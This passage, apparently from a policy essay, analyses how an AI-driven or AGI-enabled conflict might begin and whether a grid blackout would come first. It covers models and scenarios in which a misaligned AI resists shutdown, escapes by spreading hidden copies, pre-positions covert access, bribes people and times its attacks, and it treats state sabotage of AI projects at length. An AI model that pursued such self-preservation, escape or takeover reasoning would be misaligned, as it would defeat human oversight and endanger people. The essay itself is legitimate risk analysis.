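With γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown in each period, the right-hand side is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the AI would sacrifice almost 49 periods' reward to remove that risk. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 percent risk, it would sacrifice fewer than four. With γ = 0.5, even a 50 percent risk would not lead the AI to confront people, however little reward it had to give up, because it cares too little about the future.

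Saklakov then considers people who understand the AI's incentives. If the AI would lose nothing by confronting them, they have reason to shut it down first. Peace can therefore last only if the AI would be worse off fighting, for instance because its values forbid harming people. Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI without such values will confront people by default.

In this model, a more patient AI is more willing to fight, and if it is going to fight, it should do so immediately. Waiting gains it nothing because the model assumes that confrontation always succeeds and that the AI's losses from it never change. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex if delay made success more likely or reduced those losses, and the covert phase depends on delay having one of these effects.

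Removing the first assumption changes the result a good deal. If confrontation has no penalty except that a failed attempt ends in shutdown, then for the AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent risk, accepting the risk is still worth 50.25, while confrontation is worth 99 times the chance of success. The AI should now attack only if that chance is above about 51 percent. Even then, it may do better to wait if the chance is growing.

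Saklakov also defines confrontation very broadly. It includes using force, but also evading oversight or disabling the off switch, which an AI might do without anyone noticing. The model therefore gives a reason to expect an AI to resist shutdown, but not to attack infrastructure.

### Why an AI might strike early anyway

An AI may not have time to wait. In the illustration, its chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.8, so humanity's chance falls from 0.7 to 0.2. War is worth 0.56 to people now and 0.16 later. If people see this coming, they have a strong reason to attack first, a temptation similar to the one governments face with each other. Goldstein points out that the rising side, here the AI, may expect this and strike before they do.

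Replacement can create the same urgency. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the AI 2027 scenario so that the leading company has close competitors and the US government orders Agent-4 to shut down. Commenting on the new version, Kokotajlo conceded a flaw in the gentler of AI 2027's two endings, where Agent-4 simply gives in when people shut it down.

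This time Agent-4 anticipates the danger. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, allies with China's leading AI, and then sends more copies to data centers around the world. Later it releases itself publicly and offers its services to dozens of governments. Some use it for cyber attacks to slow American AI development, and the United States responds with cyber attacks of its own.

The two allied AIs estimate only a 10 percent chance of taking over. They decide to force a crisis anyway, because an American AI with far more computing power will soon overtake them. In December 2027 an Iranian drone swarm strikes an American company's data center in the United Arab Emirates. When the United States retaliates only mildly, the AIs give up on a world war and negotiate, and together they end up with three-quarters of outer space.

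In the bargaining model, a weak AI might take that gamble to get a better deal. A 10 percent chance of victory is worth less than 0.1, so the war itself was a bad prospect. But the threat of war was valuable, because the American side had more to lose and was more averse to risk. An attacker that wants a deal has reason to choose an early strike that is alarming but limited. A blackout might serve that purpose. In the story, cyber attacks on AI projects came first, then a drone strike.

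Critch and Tsimerman describe a less calculating AI. A social media company's system worries that people might shut it off, or die out in a disaster and stop supplying it with electricity. It bribes and frightens an employee of another company into copying a more capable AI for it. The two systems then seize control of the internet and announce this to the world. A global war follows between people who accept their rule and people who do not. The conflict begins with a cyber operation, but the AIs want the networks to keep working.

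Fear of shutdown gives an AI more reason to escape than to attack, because an AI with hidden copies can go back to waiting. Replacement is harder to avoid, since hidden copies do not stop a rival from improving. An early strike is therefore most likely from an AI that has already escaped and is falling behind a rival. It would have reason to attack whatever was helping the rival improve, such as data centers, chip factories or their electricity supply.

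### Quiet intrusion and a blackout

Quiet intrusion fits a strategy of waiting. Hidden access to other people's computers can improve the AI's later chance of winning without much increasing the risk of shutdown, as long as nobody finds it. States already gain such access in advance, a practice called pre-positioning. In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 does the same, planting hidden access in all the military software it can reach while still presenting itself as a helpful adviser.

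Even so, a waiting AI might hack less than people expect, because each intrusion risks detection. In the scenario AI 2027, an AI called Agent-4 treats copying itself out of its developer's computers as a last resort, since it would then have little computing power, no alibi and no powerful allies. It also has less need to break in anywhere, because its developer, OpenBrain, has put it in charge of the company's cybersecurity.

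An AI that caused a blackout would give up the option of waiting, because engineers would examine the systems that failed. They might find hidden access that the AI was saving for later, and operators elsewhere might disconnect their equipment as a precaution. The AI might escape blame for months, as the slow inquiry into the blackout in Spain and Portugal suggests, but it would have used up an opportunity and put people on guard. It might also have cut off some of the electricity it needs.

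A patient AI might still cause a blackout at the end, as part of the decisive attack, when it no longer matters who notices. The power failure would then come at about the same time as the biological weapons or drones, so it might be too late to serve as a warning.

The AI could also use a blackout to make other people fight. Clymer's U3 starts a war with fabricated intelligence, and a power failure that seemed to be a rival country's work could do the same. The first damage would then come from a cyber attack on infrastructure, as in the familiar story, but the public would see a war between two governments and might not suspect an AI.

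## The case that governments would strike first

An AI that expects to grow stronger has reasons to keep quiet, but governments that fear each other may not wait. They already have hackers, war plans and enemies. On this view, government leaders would order the first cyber attack, either because AGI had given them a weapon they expected to win with or because a rival was close to getting such a weapon.

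### A splendid first cyber strike

Mitre's testimony drew on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, another RAND researcher. The first danger on their list is a "wonder weapon", and their example is an AGI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in enemy networks that it allows "a splendid first cyber strike." In Cold War planning, a splendid first strike meant one that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could launch any. The cyber version would leave the victim unable to hack back.

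AGI would matter because skilled hackers are scarce. Someone has to find each weakness, learn to exploit it and keep the access working, which limits how many networks a state can prepare to attack. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that this shortage of experts has done more than anything else to keep cyber operations from having strategic effects, and that AI will ease it. A state with the equivalent of a million expert programmers could work on all of its rival's military networks at once.

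The political scientist James Fearon replied to Mitre and Predd in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He points out that an AGI much better at breaking into networks should also be much better at finding intruders and shutting them out. A state that got AGI first could therefore lose its advantage when its rival caught up, which is a reason to strike early.

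Fearon accepts that a large lead in AI could help an army a great deal, at least for a while. If one side could clear every intruder out of its own systems and disable the enemy's command networks, its troops and missiles would face a much weaker opponent. If both sides had similar AI, complicated operations might look riskier, because neither side could be sure that its own systems were clean. Fearon thinks this could be "a mild force for peace."

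A government could strike first without causing a blackout. Military sites usually have their own generators, and a national power cut would alert every hacking unit the attack had missed.

### Sabotage as deterrence

A government losing the race to AGI has to stop a weapon that does not exist yet. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence around this problem. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

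Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the idea that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone else could copy or counter them. Its rivals could not rely on its promises. In a later defense of the theory, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use the technology peacefully. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government expected this, each might hesitate to bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

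The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to sabotage an AI project before it produces anything, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They also argue that MAIM works even if nobody can prove who would be responsible for the sabotage, because a developer who expects it has reason to hold back.

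*Superintelligence Strategy* focuses most on deterring an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. A state that started this process might turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible responses as a ladder:

1. Each state spies on the other's chips, data centers and researchers to learn how close the other is to superintelligence.
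2. Insiders or hackers sabotage the project covertly, in ways that its developers might mistake for ordinary faults.
3. The attacker moves to open cyber attacks on data centers or on the power plants that feed them.
4. Missiles or other physical force destroy the data centers.
5. The conflict widens, and the attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Climbing slowly gives the other side chances to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough.

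On this escalation ladder, people cut the power to stop an AI, whereas in the familiar story an AI attacks the power grid and people are the victims. The attack on infrastructure comes third. The first hostile act would be an intrusion to spy, and the first damage might be a ruined training run that the developers blamed on a bug. The public might notice nothing until a data center lost power.

The blackout would probably be local as well. The plan calls for building data centers in rural areas, so that a rival could hit them without killing civilians. If an attack disabled a power plant that also served a nearby town, the town would lose power too, but the outage would be far smaller than a national cascading blackout.

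### Why a government might begin quietly

The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, lists targets a state might attack to hold back a rival's AI, including laboratories, chip factories, data centers, power stations, transmission lines, the AI models themselves and the people who build or fund them. The methods include missiles, hacking, assassination and propaganda, so a cyber attack on electricity is one of dozens of options.

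Still, hacking and quiet sabotage have advantages as an opening move. Nobody could bomb American data centers anonymously, because few states have the forces to do it and American sensors would detect them on the way. A state that bombed them would also risk nuclear retaliation. Small, ambiguous attacks carry much less of that risk.

Cyber attacks can also be very cheap. Good defenses deter an invasion partly because the invader would lose so much if it failed. If an attack costs almost nothing, Mueller notes, a government has little reason not to try, even with a tiny chance of success. Threatening to retaliate in kind does not help much either, because a state that is losing the race might be happy for both sides to lose their AI projects, as a chess player would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

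This is a good reason to expect a cyber operation or some other covert act to come first, but a weaker reason to expect a dramatic one, because an attack small enough to hide will usually do limited damage.

A government might also prefer not to attack. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies do the expensive work, steal or copy the results, and then put the technology to use faster. Sabotage would damage what China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built, and so worry less about America building one first.

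### Doubts about mutual sabotage

Governments can only stop a project they know about. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways the United States could misjudge China's progress. It might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that China was close to superintelligence, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or American spies might miss a better way of designing models, which satellites cannot see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations with a strong model that needed much less computing power than its American rivals.

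Arnold thinks this uncertainty could cause a spiral in which each side fears that the other suspects it of being close to a breakthrough. Each would then expect an attack and have a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem with any race to superintelligence, with or without their theory. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would make mistakes rarer. They also say that in most projections, recursive self-improvement takes months or years to reach superintelligence, so rivals would have time to respond.

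MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the case for inspections is circular. A state needs inspections to know when its rival has crossed the line, but it can only demand them by threatening to punish a violation it cannot yet detect. To avoid this, according to MIRI, the state would have to threaten something other than the suspect project, such as ordinary industry, and states have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

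Whoever is right about inspections, the reply supports much of the view that governments would strike first. If poor visibility pushes states toward early attacks regardless of anyone's theory, the danger is greatest when governments know least. Sarah Kreps, a contributor to the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, makes a similar point about the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and suggests that reaching it quickly and openly might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is itself a danger because it leads companies and governments to cut corners.

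The second difficulty is that sabotage may only delay a developer. A developer who discovers tampering with a model can restore the last good copy. Damaging the hardware is hard because chips are spread across many sites and operators can shut machines down once they notice a problem. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

MIRI also reports on tabletop exercises in which players acted as the American and Chinese governments. The players often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. The essay describes no game in which hacking, spying or even physical strikes stopped AI development. The sample is small, and players may be less cautious than presidents, but the results fit the rest of the argument.

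The value of delaying a rival depends on how far behind the attacker is. If a state is four months behind and each successful attack delays its rival by six weeks, the state needs three successes to draw level, and the rival will be harder to attack after each one. The state would therefore need a campaign rather than a single opening strike, and a campaign would be difficult to keep secret.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping the rival. Early attacks show that the attacker is serious and push the rival to spend money on protection instead of research. Hendrycks and Khoja also think today's projects are more fragile than critics think. The largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

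If sabotage only delays an AI project, the attacker has to threaten something more painful. MIRI expects MAIM to shift from blocking the project to punishing the country that runs it. The fifth rung of the ladder would then matter most, and ordinary power grids would become targets again. On this path, a national blackout would come late in the conflict, as punishment after quieter measures had failed.

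Some critics think threats of sabotage could provoke the war they are supposed to prevent. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, writing for RAND, called such threats "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, because they see the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor and its rivals as defending themselves. They admit that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

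Who counts as the aggressor may matter in court or at the United Nations. In a crisis, each government would probably believe it was defending itself, and that belief is part of the danger.

Two other critics, Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney, doubt that one country could get so far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that China and the United States may be only months apart now, but that a recursion could change this quickly. Their reply to another objection, that governments lack the foresight to prepare such attacks, is more convincing. Military hackers already have the job of getting into rivals' important systems, and need little encouragement to target data centers too.

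### What nuclear weapons leave to win

Even if a first cyber strike worked perfectly and left the victim unable to hack back, a nuclear-armed victim would still have its nuclear weapons.

Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet is quite safe from invasion because of its nuclear forces. He compares war between big powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the prize. With nuclear weapons on both sides, a serious conflict is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. AGI could add to a state's strength without making it more willing to lose a city.

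An attacker could try to disable the nuclear weapons as well. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two Carnegie Endowment researchers call hacking perhaps the most plausible way to do this. A missile cannot reach a command bunker 700 meters underground, but AI might get into the networks that carry launch orders. The disruption would only have to last until the attacker had physically destroyed the other side's mobile launchers and submarines.

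This plan has a flaw that better AI does not obviously fix. Nobody can safely test an attack on a rival's nuclear network, because the test could start an accidental nuclear war. A leader would have to order a strike with hundreds of nuclear weapons without having seen the method work, relying on an AI system's assessment.

Even a strike that destroys nearly all of a rival's warheads could be a disaster for the attacker. If the victim has 600 warheads and the strike destroys 95 percent of them, 30 survive. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could make the strike fail. Some states have also arranged to retaliate after losing contact with their leaders. British prime ministers write letters telling submarine captains what to do in that event, and the Soviet Union built an automated system called Dead Hand.

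Fearon adds that knocking out command networks has only a temporary effect, so the attacker would have to follow up with missiles or overthrow the government. A cyber attack on nuclear command would therefore begin a much larger war, and the victim would have good reason to see it that way. Nuclear states can also make such an attack harder by disconnecting more of their systems from outside networks, changing codes at random and building decoys.

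*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes other likely countermeasures that are more alarming. A president who feared assassination by drones might give more officers the power to launch. More countries might build their own versions of Dead Hand. A weak state could threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. Each would make accidental nuclear war more likely, even if AGI never came close to a disarming strike.

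Fearon's argument is about what AGI can do, but Brundage and Mueller both worry that a government might attack first because it wrongly believed a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear forces. Fearon thinks a planned disarming strike is unlikely, because few leaders would see enough benefit to justify the risk. He is more concerned about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will go first. Healey and Jervis reached much the same view about cyber weapons.

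Nuclear weapons also affect which cyber attacks are tempting. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a cyber weapon could destroy a country's infrastructure and leave its nuclear deterrent intact. The victim could then still destroy the attacker's cities. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyber attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that no rival has taken down the US grid, and think this shows that an imprecise threat can work. A rival has little to gain from a blackout in peacetime, so the record is weaker evidence of what would happen in a war. But the threat is a good reason not to begin a war against a nuclear power by causing a blackout.

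Nuclear deterrence is weaker where a nuclear state's survival is not at stake. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine mattered too little to Americans to risk a nuclear exchange. They expect a country with AGI could fight this kind of war with much more confidence. A cyber attack on infrastructure is therefore a more plausible opening in a war over territory that a nuclear power wants but does not need, or against a state without nuclear weapons, such as Venezuela and Iran when the United States used force against them in 2026.

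### Riding out an attack

Some RAND researchers would rather reduce the damage that a first strike could do. Frelinger and Mueller call their version the AGI Rideout strategy. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means surviving it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that steadied the Cold War rivalry. Submarines are the best-known example. They prevented either side from destroying the other's forces in one blow, which made it pointless to rush.

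Under Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals acquire them. The plan does not aim to win the race to AGI or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller want the government to avoid a catastrophe however the race goes and to keep as many options open as possible.

If it worked, it would weaken the motives for both kinds of opening cyber attack. A state would gain less from striking first if it could not expect to cripple its rival's hackers or AI projects in one attack, and it would be less desperate to stop the leader if it could survive falling behind for a while.

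Mueller's earlier chapter in the Kreps and colleagues collection outlines the work involved. Operators would spread out important facilities, keep backups (some of them in allied countries), conceal likely targets and strengthen their defenses against both missiles and hackers. These measures do little to threaten anyone else, but a government has to pay for most of them in advance, and they are less effective if some weak points remain, because an attacker can target those.

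Hendrycks and Khoja criticized this approach seven months before the Rideout strategy appeared, warning that an "opaque, heavily hardened race for superintelligence" would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation. They want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable, since a rival that can still stop a project later has less reason to attack it now. Mueller acknowledges that a state cannot maximize both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures rivals.

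The criticism is strongest against secrecy. A government that moved its best AI project into a bunker and told nobody what it was doing would seem to be preparing to dominate everyone else. Spare transformers, backup data centers and better defenses for the public grid would not stop rivals from seeing how far the project had got. But they would make sabotage less effective, so a state that relied on the threat of sabotage would still object.

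Other RAND work takes up parts of the same idea. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurances instead of threatening preventive war. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) presents resilience as part of competing well.

That argument may be more useful in the United States. Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and Mueller expects them to resist spending on resilience unless the government convinces them they need it. Backups and spare capacity cost money that a company could spend on a better model.

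## Whether an AI could damage the power supply it runs on

An AI that blacked out a country could cut off its own electricity, which is a reason to doubt that a conflict would begin this way. This objection is strongest for a misaligned AI, which would be attacking the society whose power stations, repair crews and chip factories keep it running. It matters much less when a government uses AGI as a weapon, because the AI would run on that government's grid and attack someone else's.

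### What a data center needs

Advanced AI models run in data centers, large buildings packed with computers. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts, or roughly the output of 55 large nuclear reactors. Electricity use by data centers built for AI rose 50 percent that year. The IEA expects total data center demand to about double by 2030, to around 3 percent of the world's electricity.

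Data centers' demand for electricity is concentrated in a few places. Aldern (2026), in *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*, reports that the largest sites use 10 percent or more of the electricity sold in at least four American states. An AI that relied on those sites would lose a lot of computing power if the grid there failed.

Data centers also need cooling, spare parts and staff. The biggest centers draw up to 5 million gallons of water a day, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), and a cooling failure can destroy the computers. Water companies need electricity too, so a long blackout could stop the cooling at a site that still had power.

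When the grid fails, a data center's batteries take over at once and its generators follow. Most operators use diesel generators, according to the Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). Microsoft keeps up to 48 hours' worth of fuel on site, according to its *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022). Once that fuel runs out, a site depends on deliveries.

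Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* calls it nearly impossible to refuel a 500-megawatt site during an outage. Enchanted Rock sells an alternative to diesel, but the amount of fuel needed supports its claim. Diesel generators typically burn about 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour, so the site would need about 840,000 gallons a day, or roughly a hundred tanker trucks.

The objection does not hold for short blackouts, which a misaligned AI could cause without shutting itself down. Spain's blackout in April 2025 lasted less than 16 hours, and a site with two days of fuel could have run through it. But people can get through a short blackout too, and one long enough to cripple a country would outlast the diesel. According to *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper by ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, most AI data centers have only short-term backup power, and losing a key transformer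 could take a site offline for months.

### The drone strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that a drone landing nearby damaged a third site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power supply, and in some cases the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. The American Security Project describes this as the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers able to run AI.

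AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that the sites were so exposed because they are huge and hard to hide, and their guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. Amazon's main protection is to divide each region into at least three zones, some distance apart but within 100 kilometers of one another, so that other buildings can take over if one fails. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that Amazon could easily absorb the loss of one data center. Losing several in the same zone might leave too little capacity.

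The disruption stayed local in the first days, but repairs took far longer than two days of fuel would cover. At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones. By then its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Amazon gave no date for recovery, and the Emirates were considering underground data centers (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*).

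Amazon had money, engineers and suppliers in the rest of the world and still could not restore these sites in six months. An AI that lost its data centers in a general collapse would have much less help. The strikes are weaker evidence about how an AI-driven conflict would begin, because the attacker was a government that used physical force and did not depend on the buildings it hit.

### How long an AI would need people

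A post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, makes a broader argument from this dependence. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that losing to a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. The post responds that the AI would probably not survive either, because power stations need people to run them and factories to make their spare parts. AI chips also last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes a chain of specialized companies in several countries, whose engineers learned much of what they know on the job.

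A very capable AI might work out how to make chips and maintain its own power grid. But it could not be sure it had succeeded without practice, and people would notice that practice more easily than they would notice the AI lying about its goals. The AI might instead persuade or coerce the people who have these skills, but it would have to win over many specialists around the world, which is harder than persuading a chosen few.

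The argument is about killing everyone, so it applies to an attack on the grid only if the attack causes a collapse so widespread that repair crews and factories stop working. An AI that accepted the argument would build its robots before causing any such collapse, as the AI in the AI 2027 scenario does.

Critics mostly agree that an AI would need a working human economy for a while, but disagree about how long. Some imagine that all people have died and that one AI as clever as a brilliant scientist is left, with a chip, a rooftop solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels last 25 to 30 years. The robots could collect chips from houses and abandoned data centers, repair each other and build crude new robots out of car parts. Each extra chip would run another copy of the AI. With nobody left to stop them, they could eventually make chips by methods simpler than today's but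 too slow to be profitable, though this might take a very long time.

Others reply that a rooftop solar panel could not power an AI in a large data center. They argue that without staff, the grid would fail within days or weeks, and that robots made from scrap might get worse with each generation. They conclude that an AI would need months or years to automate enough of the economy to do without people. An intermediate estimate is that robots could build a self-sufficient base, including chip factories, in about a year if the AI had already secretly taken over a country.

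Much of this disagreement is about how much computing power a capable AI needs. If one chip is enough, salvaged hardware could run many AIs, but if it takes thousands, the robots might run out of chips before they could make new ones. Today's strongest models run in large data centers, which supports the more cautious view for now. But the IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, so dependence on large data centers could shrink quickly.

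An AI would also need robots to keep a national grid running. Some general-purpose robots work for only one or two hours on a charge, according to the IEA. At the current rate of improvement, it will be about ten years before batteries let such robots work a full human shift. Humanoid robots for industry cost at least $100,000 each. These limits matter less to an AI trying to survive than to a factory owner comparing robots with workers, because the AI could swap batteries or use more robots. AI might also speed up battery research. Still, an AI would need a great many working robots, and people would probably see them being built.

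### Blacking out one region

An AI could attack the grid in one place and keep running in another. When Spain and Portugal lost power in 2025, the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. After the Gulf strikes, Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

The objection that an AI would cut off its own power hardly applies to a government with AGI, because the government's AI would run at home and the blackout would happen abroad. A war between states could therefore begin with an attack on the grid, though the government might still avoid one because it feared nuclear retaliation or wanted a more useful target.

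A misaligned AI would have a harder time protecting its own power supply. Many of the largest data centers are in the United States, one of the countries most able to fight back, so the country the AI most wanted to disable might also be the one it most needed. Moving elsewhere would be difficult because computing power is scarce. The American Security Project estimates that about 1 percent of data center capacity is free. An AI that needed much more than that would have to displace paying customers, who would notice.

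The blackout might also spread beyond the region the AI had chosen. ARI notes that data centers could make this more likely. If a cluster of them suddenly disconnected during a disturbance, the loss of so much demand could destabilize the whole region's power system. Copies of the AI in neighboring zones would offer little protection, since Amazon's zones are close enough together for one regional blackout to affect them all.

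A misaligned AI with copies elsewhere could survive a regional blackout, but that does not give it a reason to start a conflict by causing one. Most of the world's engineers, soldiers and police would still have electricity.

### Data centers with their own power plants

An AI could also rely on sites that do not use the public grid. American developers have begun building gas-fired power plants next to their data centers, because a grid connection can take years. In June 2026 the research firm Cleanview counted four such data centers completed in the previous 18 months, with a combined 2 gigawatts of generating capacity. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* attributes 1.5 gigawatts of this to Elon Musk's xAI, near Memphis. A site in Virginia has run entirely on its own turbines since September 2025.

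Operating capacity has nearly doubled since the June count, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, which would put it a little under 4 gigawatts. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed leases for more than 10 gigawatts of this kind of power, according to AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026), though most of the plants have not been built yet.

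Forecasters disagree about how many data centers will run on private power plants. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, find that the public grid still serves most American data centers, but expect private plants to power well over half of the new ones from 2028. The IEA expects such plants to cover only 6 to 13 percent of the growth in American data center capacity up to 2030. In February 2026, it checked satellite images and found that developers had not started work on three-quarters of the capacity it was tracking. Cleanview estimates 5 to 13 gigawatts for the end of 2027.

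A private plant also depends on spare turbines, a steady gas supply and human workers. Gas turbines are available only 85 to 95 percent of the time, so the IEA calculates that a 1-gigawatt data center needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines to match the reliability of a good grid. Extra turbines do not help if the one pipeline supplying them all stops. Replacing a damaged turbine could also be slow, because buyers now wait five years or more for new ones. People still have to produce the gas, run the pipeline and service the machines.

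During a blackout, these sites would be among the few large buildings with their lights on, so anyone who wanted to stop the AI could find them. Cleanview already uses satellite images to locate them.

Private power plants strengthen the claim that the grid would be attacked first, because they could extend the blackout an AI can survive from two days to perhaps several weeks, as long as gas keeps arriving. The claim is fairly weak in 2026, when few sites have such plants, but would be considerably stronger by 2030 if Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are right. An AI might then have reason to wait for the plants to be finished. They would not help it survive a general collapse, because the gas industry would collapse too.

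### Attacking networks and leaving the power on

A misaligned AI could avoid damaging its own power supply by attacking something other than electricity, but public communications are not a much better target, because the AI needs them too. ARI notes that a data center on backup power cannot deliver any service once it loses its outside fiber links. AI training is also unusually sensitive to the quality of connections between machines, and can stall if even a small fraction of the data is lost in transit. An AI with copies in several countries would have trouble coordinating them after a general network failure.

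Military networks are easier for an AI to give up than the power grid. An AI does not run on an army's command system or an air force's radios, so it would lose little by disabling them. Doing so would also weaken the people most able to bomb its data centers. Healey and Jervis expect states in a crisis to find similar targets tempting.

An AI that needs electricity from the grid has a reason not to attack it, but it could still begin a conflict with a cyber attack on military networks. People might not notice the attack until the AI or its allies followed up with physical force.

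### Threatening a blackout

An AI might get what it wanted by threatening the grid, and if the threat worked, nobody would lose power, including the AI. ARI, writing about hostile governments, argues that an attacker can send a strategic signal through limited, temporary disruption, without a full blackout. An AI could cut power to one town for an hour to show that it could do worse. The first damage would then come from a small cyber attack on the grid, followed by negotiations.

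An AI could credibly threaten to cause a two-day blackout, because it could run on backup fuel until the power returned. A threat to disable the grid for years would be much less credible, because people would know that the AI needs electricity and roughly how long its fuel would last. They might still believe the threat if the AI had other sources of power or seemed not to care what happened to it.

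Even a small demonstration that an AI could damage its power supply would reveal the AI and give governments a good reason to cut the power themselves. Threatening such damage therefore makes most sense for an AI that has to act soon.

### An AI that does not need to survive

All of this assumes that the AI wants to keep running. AI Impacts acknowledges this, but points out that dropping the assumption also weakens the usual reason to expect an attack. An AI without long-term goals might not care whether it keeps running, but it would also have less reason to seek power or fight for it.

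An AI might still damage its own power supply if it accepted its own destruction because a copy or successor would carry on with the same goals. It might also overrate its robots and destroy a grid it still needed. AI Impacts compares an attack that also destroys the AI to murder-suicide, which people commit even though it is a poor way to gain power.

The more likely exception is an AI whose goal is the damage itself, like the military cyber agents that Dubber and Lazar describe. Such an agent would have no reason to protect the grid it runs on, and neither would one that a terrorist group had instructed to cause as much harm as possible. Either could begin its attack with a long national blackout. But the people who built or instructed the agent would have made the decision to attack the grid.

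## What a large attack on the grid would take, and how much of it AI can do

A military AI agent built to cause damage, or a government already at war, might want a long national blackout. No cyber attack has come close to causing one. Perhaps nobody with the ability has wanted to, or perhaps the job needs more skilled people than any attacker has had. AI matters much more in the second case.

### How large the blackout would have to be

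In July 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, published Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* The paper estimates that causing $100 billion of economic damage would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyber attack on a power grid has caused so far.

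One way to check this is to multiply the number of people without power by the hours they go without it. In the scenario, 100 million people lose power for a week (168 hours), which is 16.8 billion person-hours. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to a Russian military unit, cut off over 200,000 people for several hours. A generous count of 225,000 customers for six hours each gives 1.35 million person-hours, so the scenario is about 12,400 times larger. A customer is often a whole household, so the ratio may be closer to 5,000.

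Accidents have caused far more disruption than hackers have. The table counts everyone in the Iberian blackout as without power until Spain's transmission system was fully restored, and everyone in the 2003 blackout as without power for two days. Some places waited longer in 2003, but many had power back much sooner, so both totals are probably too high.

| Blackout | People affected | Hours | Person-hours | Share of the $100 billion scenario |
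|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine 2015, cyber attack | 225,000 customers | 6 | 1.35 million | 0.008% |
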